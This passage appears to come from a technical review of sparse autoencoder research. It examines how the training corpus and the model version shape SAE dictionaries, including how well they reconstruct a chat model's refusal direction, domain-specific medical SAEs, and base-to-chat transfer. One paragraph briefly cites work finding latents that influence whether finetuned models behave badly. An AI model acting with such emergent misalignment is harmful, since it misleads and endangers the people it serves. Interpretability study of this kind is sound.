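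Kissane and colleagues compared $r$ and $\hat r$ by cosine similarity and by relative error, $\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2 / \lVert r\rVert^2$. Relative error also depends on length, so a reconstruction with exactly the right direction but half the correct length has a similarity of 1 and a relative error of 0.25. The chat SAE was clearly better on both measures, although it used fewer latents per token on chat text.

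Another SAE, trained on only 100 million tokens, all from user prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, also produced a higher similarity than the Pile SAE. An SAE can therefore improve on this task without training on any refusals, as long as its corpus contains the kind of request that leads to them.

A good reconstruction is easier to interpret if it needs only a few latents. To see how many each SAE needed, the researchers ranked its latents by coefficient size, kept the top $k$, and used linear regression to find the weights that best reproduced $r$. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to get a lower error than the chat SAE got with one.

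With a single latent, the lowest possible relative error depends only on the angle between its direction and the refusal direction:

$$\min_c \frac{\lVert r - c\,d\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2} = 1 - \cos^2(d, r)$$

A latent with a similarity of 0.6, for instance, would leave an error of 0.64. Ranking latents by coefficient doesn't always find the best group, so a more thorough search might find a smaller set in the Pile SAE, but that set would have to be far smaller to close the gap.

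### What the top latents respond to

Kissane and colleagues examined the three latents with the largest coefficients in each SAE. A positive coefficient means the latent is more active on harmful instructions.

| SAE | Coefficient | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Turn markers at the end of a harmful request |
| Chat | 0.92 | The same, often after requests with sexual content |
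| Chat | −0.79 | Turn markers at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 1.18 | Turn markers, often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and sometimes turn markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Turn markers at the end of a harmless instruction |

The chat latents give a simple account of the refusal direction, with two for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. The first two Pile latents have no obvious connection to refusal. However, the researchers took the examples for both SAEs from about 4 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They also describe their interpretations as shallow. The Pile latents might have clearer meanings if they were labelled with text from the Pile.

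The researchers also looked for the latent in each SAE whose direction was closest to the refusal direction. The chat SAE's latent was much closer, and fired mostly on the turn markers after a harmful request. The Pile SAE's latent fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent references to harm in general. Intervening on the chat latent also affected the model's refusals more than intervening on the Pile latent did.

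This is good evidence that the chat latent's direction affects the model's behaviour. But it isn't independent of the similarity result, because any direction close enough to one that affects refusal should have a similar effect. The intervention also doesn't test whether the latent fires on the right texts.

### Changing the model as well as the text

Chat training usually teaches a model to refuse, so the choice of model might matter more than the choice of text. To test this, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of the same model, keeping the text, chat format and settings unchanged. The table shows how each of the four SAEs scored on its own model and corpus.

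| Model | Corpus | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Chat | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |
| Base | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 54 | 80.1% | 98.4% |
| Base | The Pile | 56 | 79.3% | 98.1% |

The scores are too close to give much reason to prefer one SAE for studying refusal. The next test measured how well each of the four SAEs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model and chat text produced a reconstruction and a best single latent that were both more similar to that direction than those of the SAE trained on the chat model and the Pile.

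To see what this implies, let $s(\text{model}, \text{corpus})$ be the similarity of the reconstruction. The result is

$$s(\text{base}, \text{chat text}) > s(\text{chat}, \text{Pile})$$

After subtracting $s(\text{base}, \text{Pile})$ from both sides, the left side is the gain from changing only the corpus, and the right side is the gain from changing only the model. So, starting from the base model and the Pile, switching to chat text helped more than switching to the chat model.

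The most likely reason is that the two versions of the model represent harmful requests in similar ways. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains refusals by other assistants, and a base model can predict the next token in these transcripts better if it detects when a refusal is likely. It could therefore have a useful direction for predicting refusals before any training as an assistant.

But the result doesn't show that further training leaves the model's features unchanged, or that the choice of model never matters. If chat training had created an entirely new feature, the base model's activations would not contain it, whatever text was used. Refusal may also be an especially favourable case, because the base model's training data probably included many refusals and warnings. For other behaviours, the model could matter more than the corpus.

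### One seed and one target

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE for each combination of model and corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary with the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the sparsity-penalty design used here is less sensitive to the seed than TopK, but whether a dictionary has one latent so close to the refusal direction could still depend partly on the seed.

Other results make luck a less likely explanation. Three SAEs trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE: the main one, the one trained only on prompts, and the one trained on the base model. But all three were compared with the same Pile SAE, so an unlucky seed for it could still have exaggerated the gap. The ranking of the two corpora is therefore more certain than the comparison of 32 latents with one.

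The choice of target also favours the chat corpus. Harmful requests are much more common in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in the Pile, so the frequency argument predicts this result. It also predicts the opposite result for a target that is common in the Pile but rare in chats, such as the difference between court opinions and patents. The experiment didn't include such a target, so it supports choosing training text that contains the concept of interest, but not the broader claim that chat text gives a better dictionary of a chat model.

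The target $r$ may be too simple. It is the difference between two averages, so it combines everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including topic and wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several geometrically distinct directions that all affect how often a model refuses. They differ mainly in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy, asking for missing context or gently changing the subject. If refusal has several parts like these, a dictionary that reconstructs $r$ with one latent isn't necessarily closer to the model's own features than one that uses several.

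*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies an SAE trained on a base model and general text to the instruction-tuned version of that model. The SAE breaks the refusal direction into seven latents for manners of speaking, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. The direction has its causal effect through the opening word "As", which only one of the seven promotes. The ranking of the latents is correlational, but they are at least recognisable, unlike the leading latents of Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE.

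### Missing or divided differently

Kissane and colleagues attribute their result to frequency. Text about harm is fairly common in the Pile, but harmful instructions are rare, so a dictionary of about 32,000 latents is unlikely to use one for them. The Pile SAE has a latent for references to harm but none for the end of a harmful request, which would be an omission under this explanation.

The numbers are plausible. If the frequency threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet also held for Qwen and every latent were alive, a concept would need to occur on about one token in 33,000 to have an even chance of getting a latent. The earlier estimate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, one token in 5,700, is nearly six times that frequency. In the Pile, a document that happens to be a harmful instruction, followed by the marker for a reply, is probably much rarer.

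The need for more than 32 latents could reflect either redrawing, where the same content is divided among many latents, or omission, where the direction has no latent of its own and other latents each represent a little of it. The lower similarity of the Pile SAE's full reconstruction suggests omission, since some of the refusal direction is missing even when every latent contributes, but both effects could be present.

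Leask and colleagues' test for missing latents, called stitching, could help tell them apart. If adding the chat SAE's refusal latent to the Pile SAE lowered the reconstruction error on new harmful requests, the Pile SAE must have lacked some of the information in that latent.

A wider dictionary would provide another test. Kissane and colleagues suggest trying the public SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents, but they didn't try them. If the problem is mainly that a Pile SAE lacks a latent for harmful requests, widening it should eventually add one, and the number of latents needed to reconstruct the refusal direction should fall sharply. If wider dictionaries mostly add latents for particular weapons or drugs, that number could stay high.

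*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers indirect support for using a wider dictionary. Its SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on GPT-4o's base model, using documents like those used in pretraining. The researchers applied it to conversations with further-trained versions of the model and found persona latents that affected whether those versions behaved badly. A very wide dictionary trained on general text can therefore contain latents that matter in chats. But the study didn't test the refusal direction or compare widths, so a smaller dictionary might have worked too.

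### Evidence from larger models

Chat text had already looked promising in practice. In September 2024, two months before Kissane and colleagues published their results, *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) described SAEs trained for Llama 3 8B by the interpretability company Goodfire. After trying many settings and combinations of datasets, the company found that LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the most effective features for chat applications. This was a practical judgement for a product, not a controlled experiment.

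Goodfire later released SAEs trained on the same corpus, LMSYS-Chat-1M, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It removed latents that were dead or that it considered harmful, which made up about 30% of the 8B model's SAE and 3.5% of the 70B model's. Many of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the company attributed to parts of the corpus. The chat data that helps an SAE learn a refusal latent can evidently also give it latents for the unpleasant content that users typed.

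Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran the closest repeat of the refusal test in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They continued training Gemma Scope SAEs for five layers of Gemma-2-2B, originally trained on the base model, on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the chat model's refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. A rescaled reconstruction could therefore capture 96% of the direction's squared length, up from 74%.

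These SAEs use the JumpReLU design and were trained on a different developer's model, so the benefit of chat text isn't limited to Qwen or to SAEs with a standard sparsity penalty. But this comparison is less controlled than the Qwen one, because the second set of SAEs also had extra training and was adapted to a different version of the model. We therefore can't attribute the improvement to the corpus alone. The first set also did fairly well, whereas the Pile SAE for Qwen mostly failed to give a compact account of refusal.

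Yeo and colleagues' scores again show how insensitive loss recovered can be. On replies the model had written itself, loss recovered was 98% to 99% before the extra training and rounded to 100% afterwards. Over the same layers, the prediction loss added by the SAE fell from 0.13–0.18 to 0.02–0.04.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported related results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had originally trained their SAEs on the chat model's activations from pretraining text presented as user prompts, much like Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE. Training new SAEs on chat data, or continuing to train the old ones on it, made the latents better at detecting harmful requests. The two approaches worked about equally well, so the team recommends the one that takes less compute, which is to take an SAE already trained on pretraining text and train it a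 little further on chats.

Even then, the improved SAEs closed only about half the gap to a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. This suggests that the choice of corpus explains only part of what the original SAEs missed. The team measured detection, not the reconstruction of a refusal direction, and none of these studies repeated the full comparison of two models and two corpora.

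How researchers feed the same conversations to the model can also matter. SAE training often joins unrelated texts into fixed-length blocks, so the model can read the end of one conversation while processing the next. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead processed chat data sequentially for instruction-tuned models. Their log-scaled reconstruction error was 0.65, versus 5.20 for the baseline. Two SAEs described as trained on the same chat dataset may therefore have learned from quite different activations.

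Some researchers now use much narrower corpora. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes an SAE for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained only on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts. This mix favors latents that separate the two kinds of prompt, however prominent that distinction is in the model's ordinary use. The researchers then selected refusal latents using 11,000 prompts, 9,200 of them from the SAE's training set. This overlap makes it harder to tell whether the selected latents would work equally well on other prompts.

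When a reader asked about training on refusals alone, one of the Qwen experiment's authors guessed that it would cause more feature splitting. With few concepts to learn, an SAE of the same width could use its spare latents for niche combinations of them. The reader suggested using an SAE with fewer latents to compensate. Smith and colleagues tried a less drastic change to the training data. They added the prompts from their detection task to the chat data, sometimes several times over, and found no significant difference in detection.

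## Dictionaries trained on a single domain

Since a dictionary mostly has latents for what is common in its corpus, researchers interested in one subject could train a dictionary only on text about that subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine, and their SAEs reconstructed activations considerably better than general ones. They conclude that the field should move from broad to domain-specific training. But better reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are closer to the model's features, especially since their medical corpus consists almost entirely of exam questions in one format.

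### A corpus of medical exam questions

O'Neill and colleagues combined six public datasets into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. One collection of medical entrance exam questions supplied 183,000 of these, and all but 450 of the 195,000 examples were multiple choice. The researchers gave every example the same layout, with the question, the options, the correct answer and, where available, an explanation. They expected this to reduce the number of latents that represent only the structure of the text.

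The medical JumpReLU SAEs were trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 49 million tokens of medical text, and had 16,384 to about a million latents. At every L0, they explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models, and they also had higher loss recovered.

The medical SAEs got their better scores with far less data than Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained on billions of tokens. This is consistent with the web-text experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, where 50 million tokens were enough for good reconstruction but not for stable latents. Medical text is less varied than web text, so its latents might stabilise sooner. O'Neill and colleagues report no repeat training runs with different seeds, which would have shown how many of their latents reappear.

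### Sample latents and their scores

To measure interpretability, the researchers used F1 to score how well automatic descriptions of the latents predicted which other passages would activate them. Some of the latents they list for each side are:

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
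| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Words for exceptions or inclusions | 0.92 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

The medical latents in the full lists are more specific to medicine, but their descriptions are no more accurate. The average F1 score is 0.95 for both the ten medical latents and the nine from Gemma Scope. O'Neill and colleagues report higher scores for the medical SAE over a larger sample, but that SAE has about 65,000 latents, while the general one they compare it with has about 32,000.

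The lists also can't show what Gemma Scope lacks. It may well have a latent for mononucleosis that didn't make the list, and the medical SAE still has to represent words like "often" somehow. To show that a concept is missing, the researchers would have had to choose medical concepts in advance and look for each in both dictionaries.

### What the reconstruction leaves over

O'Neill and colleagues also studied the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. If the dictionary omits a feature with direction $a$ and strength $z$, the error contains $za$, which a linear function of the activation $x$ can often predict. An error that is easy to predict linearly therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing latents.

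The medical SAEs' errors were harder to predict linearly than Gemma Scope's, but more of the activations' variance remained unexplained after the linear prediction was added to the reconstruction. Suppose a general SAE explains 65% of the variance and the linear prediction adds 25 percentage points, leaving 10% unexplained. If a medical SAE explains 80% and the prediction adds 5 points, 15% remains unexplained. The medical SAE's total error is smaller, but the part that the linear prediction misses is larger.

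The researchers describe this nonlinear remainder as smaller, which contradicts their own measure. They also conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature needed for its domain, but their analysis supports only the weaker conclusion that the medical SAEs leave less linear structure in the error. Some of that structure could come from the layout of exam questions, since a missing latent for "this is an answer option" would also produce a linear error.

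### Medicine or exam format

A narrow dictionary can score much better without representing its subject any better. Suppose that 30% of the variance in the exam corpus comes from format (layout and stock phrases) and the other 70% from medical content. A general SAE that explains 40% of the format variance and 75% of the content variance explains 64.5% of the total. A medical SAE that explains 95% of the format variance and the same 75% of the content variance explains 81% of the total, so its entire gain of 16.5 percentage points comes from format.

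It is hard to tell from the paper whether this happened, because it doesn't name the text behind the variance scores or report a held-out test set. The interpretability scores come from the training corpus. Some of the sample latents are also ambiguous. The latent for exceptions could reflect questions of the form "all of the following are true except", and another, which the paper calls a "lapse" feature, fires on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, which are quite different conditions that share a word.

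Testing both SAEs on clinical notes and on law exams would help separate the effect of subject from that of format. If the medical SAE outperformed the other on the notes, that would suggest it had learned medical content that transfers. Doing better on the law exams would suggest it had learned the format of multiple-choice questions. O'Neill and colleagues tested only medicine.

The paper also argues that domain-specific training reduces feature absorption, but doesn't measure this. A medical corpus could create new cases of absorption. If mononucleosis is common enough to get its own latent, that latent can absorb the direction for infections in general. The discussion section cites steering experiments as evidence that the latents give better control of the model, but the paper doesn't present the results.

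*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) goes further in testing medical SAEs on unfamiliar data. It trained SAEs on text embeddings from three models and tested them on six datasets, some of them outside the training domain. The latents remained interpretable on the unfamiliar data, and some sparsity helped reduce overfitting to the training corpus. But these SAEs were also trained to match queries with relevant documents, so the results may not carry over to SAEs trained only to reconstruct a language model's activations.

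### Retrieving text about rare concepts

Researchers can adapt a general dictionary to a domain instead of training one from scratch. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) calls the result a Specialized SAE. The researchers start with a small sample of text about the subject, search a large general corpus for similar text, and continue training the general SAE on what they find.

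For physics, they began with a sample of 9,200 tokens from preprints and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. They compared searching by shared words with searching by embedding similarity. They also tried reranking the results by how closely each text's effect on the SAE's weights matched the sample's effect. The SAE was a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2B, and the baseline was the same SAE trained further on all of OpenWebText.

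The specialised SAEs preserved the model's predictions on physics preprints better than the baseline did at the same L0. Choosing the training text by embedding search worked better than choosing it by word search, and reranking gave a small further improvement. These preprint results are averages over three seeds. A second test used physics instructions, which cover the same subject in a different format. Embedding search still did better, and the SAE trained on the results of word search did much worse than it had on preprints.

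The researchers also trained an SAE repeatedly on the original sample. This improved the scores on preprints but lowered them on instructions, which suggests that the SAE had overfitted to the structure of the sample. This result is the clearest evidence here that a narrow dictionary can improve on its own kind of text by learning the format. It also suggests that retrieval has a practical advantage, since web pages about physics are more varied than a small set of preprints.

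Even retrieved text has common and rare concepts, and ordinary training favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the tokens with the largest losses:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the SAE's loss on token $i$, and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 for $t=1$ and 4.9 for $t=10$. With a large tilt, the SAE can lower the tilted loss only by reducing its loss on the worst token.

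In the physics experiment, the tilted SAEs represented more of the rare tokens, and their latents had more accurate descriptions than the baseline's. Without the tilt, the specialised SAE preserved the model's predictions better than the baseline, but its latents' descriptions were no more accurate. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee more interpretable latents.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised latents help change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They then switched off the latents most responsible for that reliance. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile and adapted general dictionaries for every layer to this text.

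On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the original classifier was right only 24.4% of the time for the group it handled worst. Switching off latents raised this to 76.0% with the general dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialised ones. These gains are better evidence than a reconstruction score that the latents correspond to something the classifier uses. The specialised dictionaries' advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers also retrained the classifier, with scores of 89.0% and 89.5%. The researchers also needed labelled, balanced data to choose which latents to switch off, which may not always be available.

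### A second dictionary for the errors

Training a general SAE on one domain can damage it for everything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the original SAE unchanged. They run it on text from the new domain, calculate its error on each token, and train a small second SAE to predict that error. In use, they add the two outputs together:

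$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second SAE takes the original activation as input and has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. It has no decoder constant, so it adds nothing when none of its latents are active.

For a general SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, the second SAE raised explained variance from 57.1% to 71.6% on chemistry text, from 45.5% to 72.5% on Russian, and from 34.8% to 69.5% on Japanese. The method also worked with a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, although the gain on Russian was much smaller, from 65.7% to 71.3%.

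The table compares several methods on United Nations debates by their explained variance for Qwen, with L0 in brackets. Each method used a billion tokens from this domain.

| Method | General web text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE, unchanged | 71.9% (50) | 69.3% (56) |
| Second SAE trained on errors | 71.9% (50) | 77.4% (61) |
| 1,024 extra latents in the same SAE | 71.6% (52) | 77.4% (64) |
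| Continued training of the whole SAE | 51.5% (81) | 85.0% (50) |

Continued training gave by far the best score on the debates but lost about 20 percentage points on general text. Methods like Muhamed and colleagues' could have the same problem, although their physics run was only 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, so the loss may have been much smaller. Adding latents to the original SAE worked almost as well as training a second SAE. On chemistry and Russian, adding latents explained slightly more variance, though it used more latents per token.

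The second SAE also has to train for long enough. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, but after 200 million the change was below 1%. A team with only a few million tokens about a rare subject might therefore make its dictionary worse on other text. Koriagin and colleagues also used the second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates together, with little loss in any domain.

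They report that the second SAE's latents are less similar to the original ones than those from other methods, and take this as a sign that they represent new information. But training on errors can also produce new directions that aren't features of the model. Take the earlier example of two features with orthonormal directions $a$ and $b$ that a general SAE merges into one latent. When $a$ appears alone at strength $z$, the SAE returns $\frac{z}{2}(a+b)$, so its error is

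$$za - \frac{z}{2}(a+b) = \frac{z}{2}(a-b)$$

A second SAE can correct this with a latent in the direction $a-b$. This latent is at right angles to the merged one, so it looks completely new, and it may have a clear description because it fires when $a$ appears without $b$. But increasing its activation adds $a$ and subtracts $b$. The method works as intended for an omission, where the error is $za$. After redrawing, though, the new latent may only be a correction to the old dictionary.

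The descriptions of the second SAE's latents scored an average of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the original. But Koriagin and colleagues scored the new latents on chemistry text and the original ones on educational web pages, so the difference in text could explain some of the gap. The chemistry text seems unusually predictable. With the general SAE in place, Qwen's prediction loss was 0.935 on chemistry text and 2.385 on web text.

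### Three ways to use the same textbooks

Jacob Drori compared three ways to adapt SAEs to a domain in the online post *Domain-specific SAEs*. He continued training a general SAE for Gemma 2B, trained a small SAE from scratch, and trained another small SAE on the general one's errors. All three methods used textbooks on subjects such as biology, physics and mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The small SAEs were an eighth as wide as the general one.

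Continued training and the small SAE trained from scratch preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the SAE trained on errors. But continued training produced hardly any new latents. The encoder weights barely changed, so the latents fired on the same texts as before and had the same interpretations. Drori suggests that the SAE improved by shifting all its directions slightly towards physics. Had he chosen a method by prediction scores alone, he would have learned almost nothing new about how the model represents physics.

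This seems to conflict with Muhamed and colleagues' finding that a sparse autoencoder represents more rare tokens after continued training. But they identified those tokens from the output words that each latent's direction promotes, and directions can change even if the latents keep firing on the same texts. Drori also used different training data and settings.

Compared with the SAE trained from scratch, the SAE trained on errors had latents that fired less often on OpenWebText and were less similar to the general SAE's. Drori and a second rater scored 100 latents from each small SAE for how specific they were to mathematics, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Latents from the SAE trained on errors scored higher, and a similar test on biology gave the same result. The raters marked 22 of the 200 latents from the SAEs trained on errors as especially good, compared with 7 of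 the 200 from those trained from scratch. One of the latents they marked responded to associativity in mathematics textbooks and never fired on OpenWebText.

Drori measured how often latents fired on general text, but not how well the combined SAEs reconstructed that text. His largest dataset had 10 million tokens, and Koriagin and colleagues saw damage below 100 million. That threshold may not apply to Drori's second SAE, which was wider and used a different design. Its latents rarely fired on web text, but they could still have caused damage when they did.

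### How narrow is too narrow

An SAE trained on very narrow text could fill its spare latents with niche combinations of concepts, as one of the refusal experiment's authors predicted. For example, a corpus with 200 concepts has 19,900 possible pairs, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents has room for every concept and every pair. Latents for pairs lower the sparsity penalty, and the SAE can add them without leaving anything else out.

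None of the studies above tests this prediction directly. O'Neill and colleagues' widest dictionary would be a good place to test it, since it has about a million latents, more than five for every example in the corpus. It could have latents for particular questions as well as medical concepts. But they tested interpretability on a narrower dictionary, and only for latents with at least 250 activating examples, which would have excluded many latents for niche combinations.

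Researchers could test this directly by training SAEs of the same width on the same number of tokens, while narrowing the corpus from general text to medicine, then cardiology, then heart attacks. If the prediction is right, narrower corpora should produce more latents that respond only to combinations. Repeating the test with smaller dictionaries would show whether reducing the width solves the problem. Each corpus would need enough different documents to avoid repeating text, which could also cause the SAE to overfit.

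Researchers can also focus on a domain without changing the dictionary. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) selects the latents relevant to one domain and maps which of them occur together. The selection is needed because many of the most active latents reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse. This method doesn't require training on narrow text, but it can't recover a concept that is missing from the original dictionary.

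A corpus is narrow only relative to what the model can do. O'Neill and colleagues cite SAEs trained on Evo 2, a DNA model, that have latents for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Training these SAEs on genomes leaves out much less of what the model can do than training Gemma's SAEs on medical exams does. Other work studies the text itself. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) uses a language model and SAEs to explore the corpus the model was trained on. A latent for a recurring phrase can be a useful finding there, even if it would be misleading in an account of how the model works.

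## Using a base model's dictionary on its chat version

Chat training changes a model's weights, so a dictionary trained on the base version may no longer fit. But training a new dictionary for every version takes a lot of compute, and a shared one lets researchers compare the same latents before and after chat training. Base dictionaries usually reconstruct chat models' activations well, and switching to chat text tends to increase the error more than switching to the chat model. Chat training could still add features that a base dictionary misses, because the dictionary can only reconstruct activations from the latents it already has.

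### The first transfer tests

In July 2024, four months before they published the refusal experiment, Kissane and colleagues tested whether SAEs transfer between base and chat models. For both Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, they trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version, using a middle layer of the residual stream. They then ran each SAE on the other version of its model. The training text and most of the test text came from the Pile, without chat formatting, so the main test changed only the model.

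The chat version of Mistral-7B had a prediction loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 when the activation was replaced with zeros. Replacing the activation with the base SAE's output gave nearly the same loss as using the chat SAE's, although the base SAE used more latents per token. Qwen gave similar results. The raw losses are more informative here than loss recovered, because an extra loss of 0.1 would lower loss recovered by only about 1.2 percentage points.

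These scores exclude the longest activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. In Mistral-7B, most came from line breaks and the marker that opens a text. SAEs trained on one version of the model failed to reconstruct such outliers from the other version. Outliers can also dominate an average. If one activation in 500 is 50 times as long as the others, its squared length is 2,500 times as large, so the outliers together have about five times the squared length of everything else. A reconstruction score that included them would mostly measure how well the SAE handles a few special positions.

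Even without the outliers, transfer failed for a third model, Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between its base and chat weights.

They also had the chat version of Mistral-7B answer about 50 instructions. Both SAEs reconstructed these exchanges less well than text from the Pile, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE. This was an early sign that the text might matter more than the model version.

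Kissane and colleagues fixed the outlier problem by continuing to train the Mistral base SAE on the chat version's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile. The resulting SAE reconstructed activations, including outliers, about as well as the chat SAE, which had been trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and used fewer latents per token. They didn't check whether its latents were as interpretable, or whether any had changed in meaning. In Jacob Drori's experiments with textbooks, continued training improved an SAE's scores while its latents kept firing on the same texts, so we may learn little about what chat training changed from an SAE fixed this way.

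### Models trained further on mathematics and code

Base models are also finetuned on material other than chat. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a small online study, applied public base SAEs to a version of Mistral-7B trained on math problems and a version of Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code.

| Model | Version | L0 | Loss added by the SAE | Explained variance |
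|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 83 | 0.15 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 90 | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | 54 | 0.51 | 97% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Python code | 85 | 4.21 | −1,027% |

A negative explained variance means the SAE did worse than if it had returned the average activation for every token. In the last row, its squared error was more than 11 times the variance. The Python version was trained from Gemma's chat version, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model. Kissane and colleagues had found that the first round alone was enough to stop the base model's SAEs from transferring.

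The Mistral SAE transferred much better. Its explained variance still fell by 10 percentage points, but the added loss barely changed, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same transfer.

Comparing the activations of the base and further-trained models takes little compute and would have predicted which SAE failed. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, whose SAE failed. With only two models, this is weak evidence that the comparison would work for others.

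The study also compared how individual latents fired in the two versions of each model. The average correlation between their activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma latents had a correlation above 0.8. Some latents may therefore remain usable even when the dictionary as a whole fails, although the study cautions that this could be noise.

All the tests used the SAEs' original training text, so they don't measure how well the Mistral dictionary works on mathematics problems. Someone studying the mathematics version would want to use the dictionary on those problems, and any new features would be most active there.

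### Separating the text from the model

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of text and model separately. They used two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, ranging from 2 to 9 billion parameters, and three depths in each model. Their base SAEs were TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

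Running the base model on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of SlimPajama added about 5% to the unexplained variance. Switching to the chat model while keeping the chat text added another 2% to 3%. Changing the text therefore had roughly twice the effect of changing the model. A text effect of this size is plausible, since the Qwen refusal experiment found a slightly larger one.

However, unexplained variance is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, which differs between kinds of text. Suppose an SAE has an average squared error of 2 on both web text and chat text. If the variance of the activations is 10 on web text and 8 on chat text, the unexplained share rises from 20% to 25%, even though the error is the same. This effect could account for part of the higher unexplained variance on chat text.

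The order of the changes could also matter. Galichin and colleagues didn't report reconstruction scores for the chat model on SlimPajama. If changing the model first had added 4%, and then changing the text had added another 4%, the total would be about the same but the two effects would look equal. This is less likely because changing only the model made little difference on web text in the first transfer tests.

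The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' pretraining data. Base and chat models are therefore less distinct in some families than in others, and good transfer in Qwen2.5 doesn't imply equally good transfer elsewhere.

For comparison, they trained new SAEs on the chat models with chat text. The transferred SAEs worked, but they left about 9% more variance unexplained than the new ones, even though the new ones had trained on only 0.5 billion tokens.

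### The feature-drift hypothesis

Kissane and colleagues attributed transfer to similar activations in the base and chat models. Galichin and colleagues propose another explanation, feature drift, in which chat training mostly changes when existing features activate and how strongly, without creating new ones. For example, a feature that responds to descriptions of danger in the base model might also respond to the end of a harmful request in the chat model.

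To test this, they ran both versions of each model on the same text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. They then calculated two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

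A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE captures some of what distinguishes the chat activations.

But an SAE can easily pass this test on tokens where the models differ. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, and it grows as the similarity falls. An SAE whose squared error is 12% of the squared length would therefore score 0.6 or lower on tokens where the similarity is 0.9 or lower. It would only need to reconstruct the activations reasonably well, whatever the reason they differ.

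The intersection ratio compares the sets of active latents, $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

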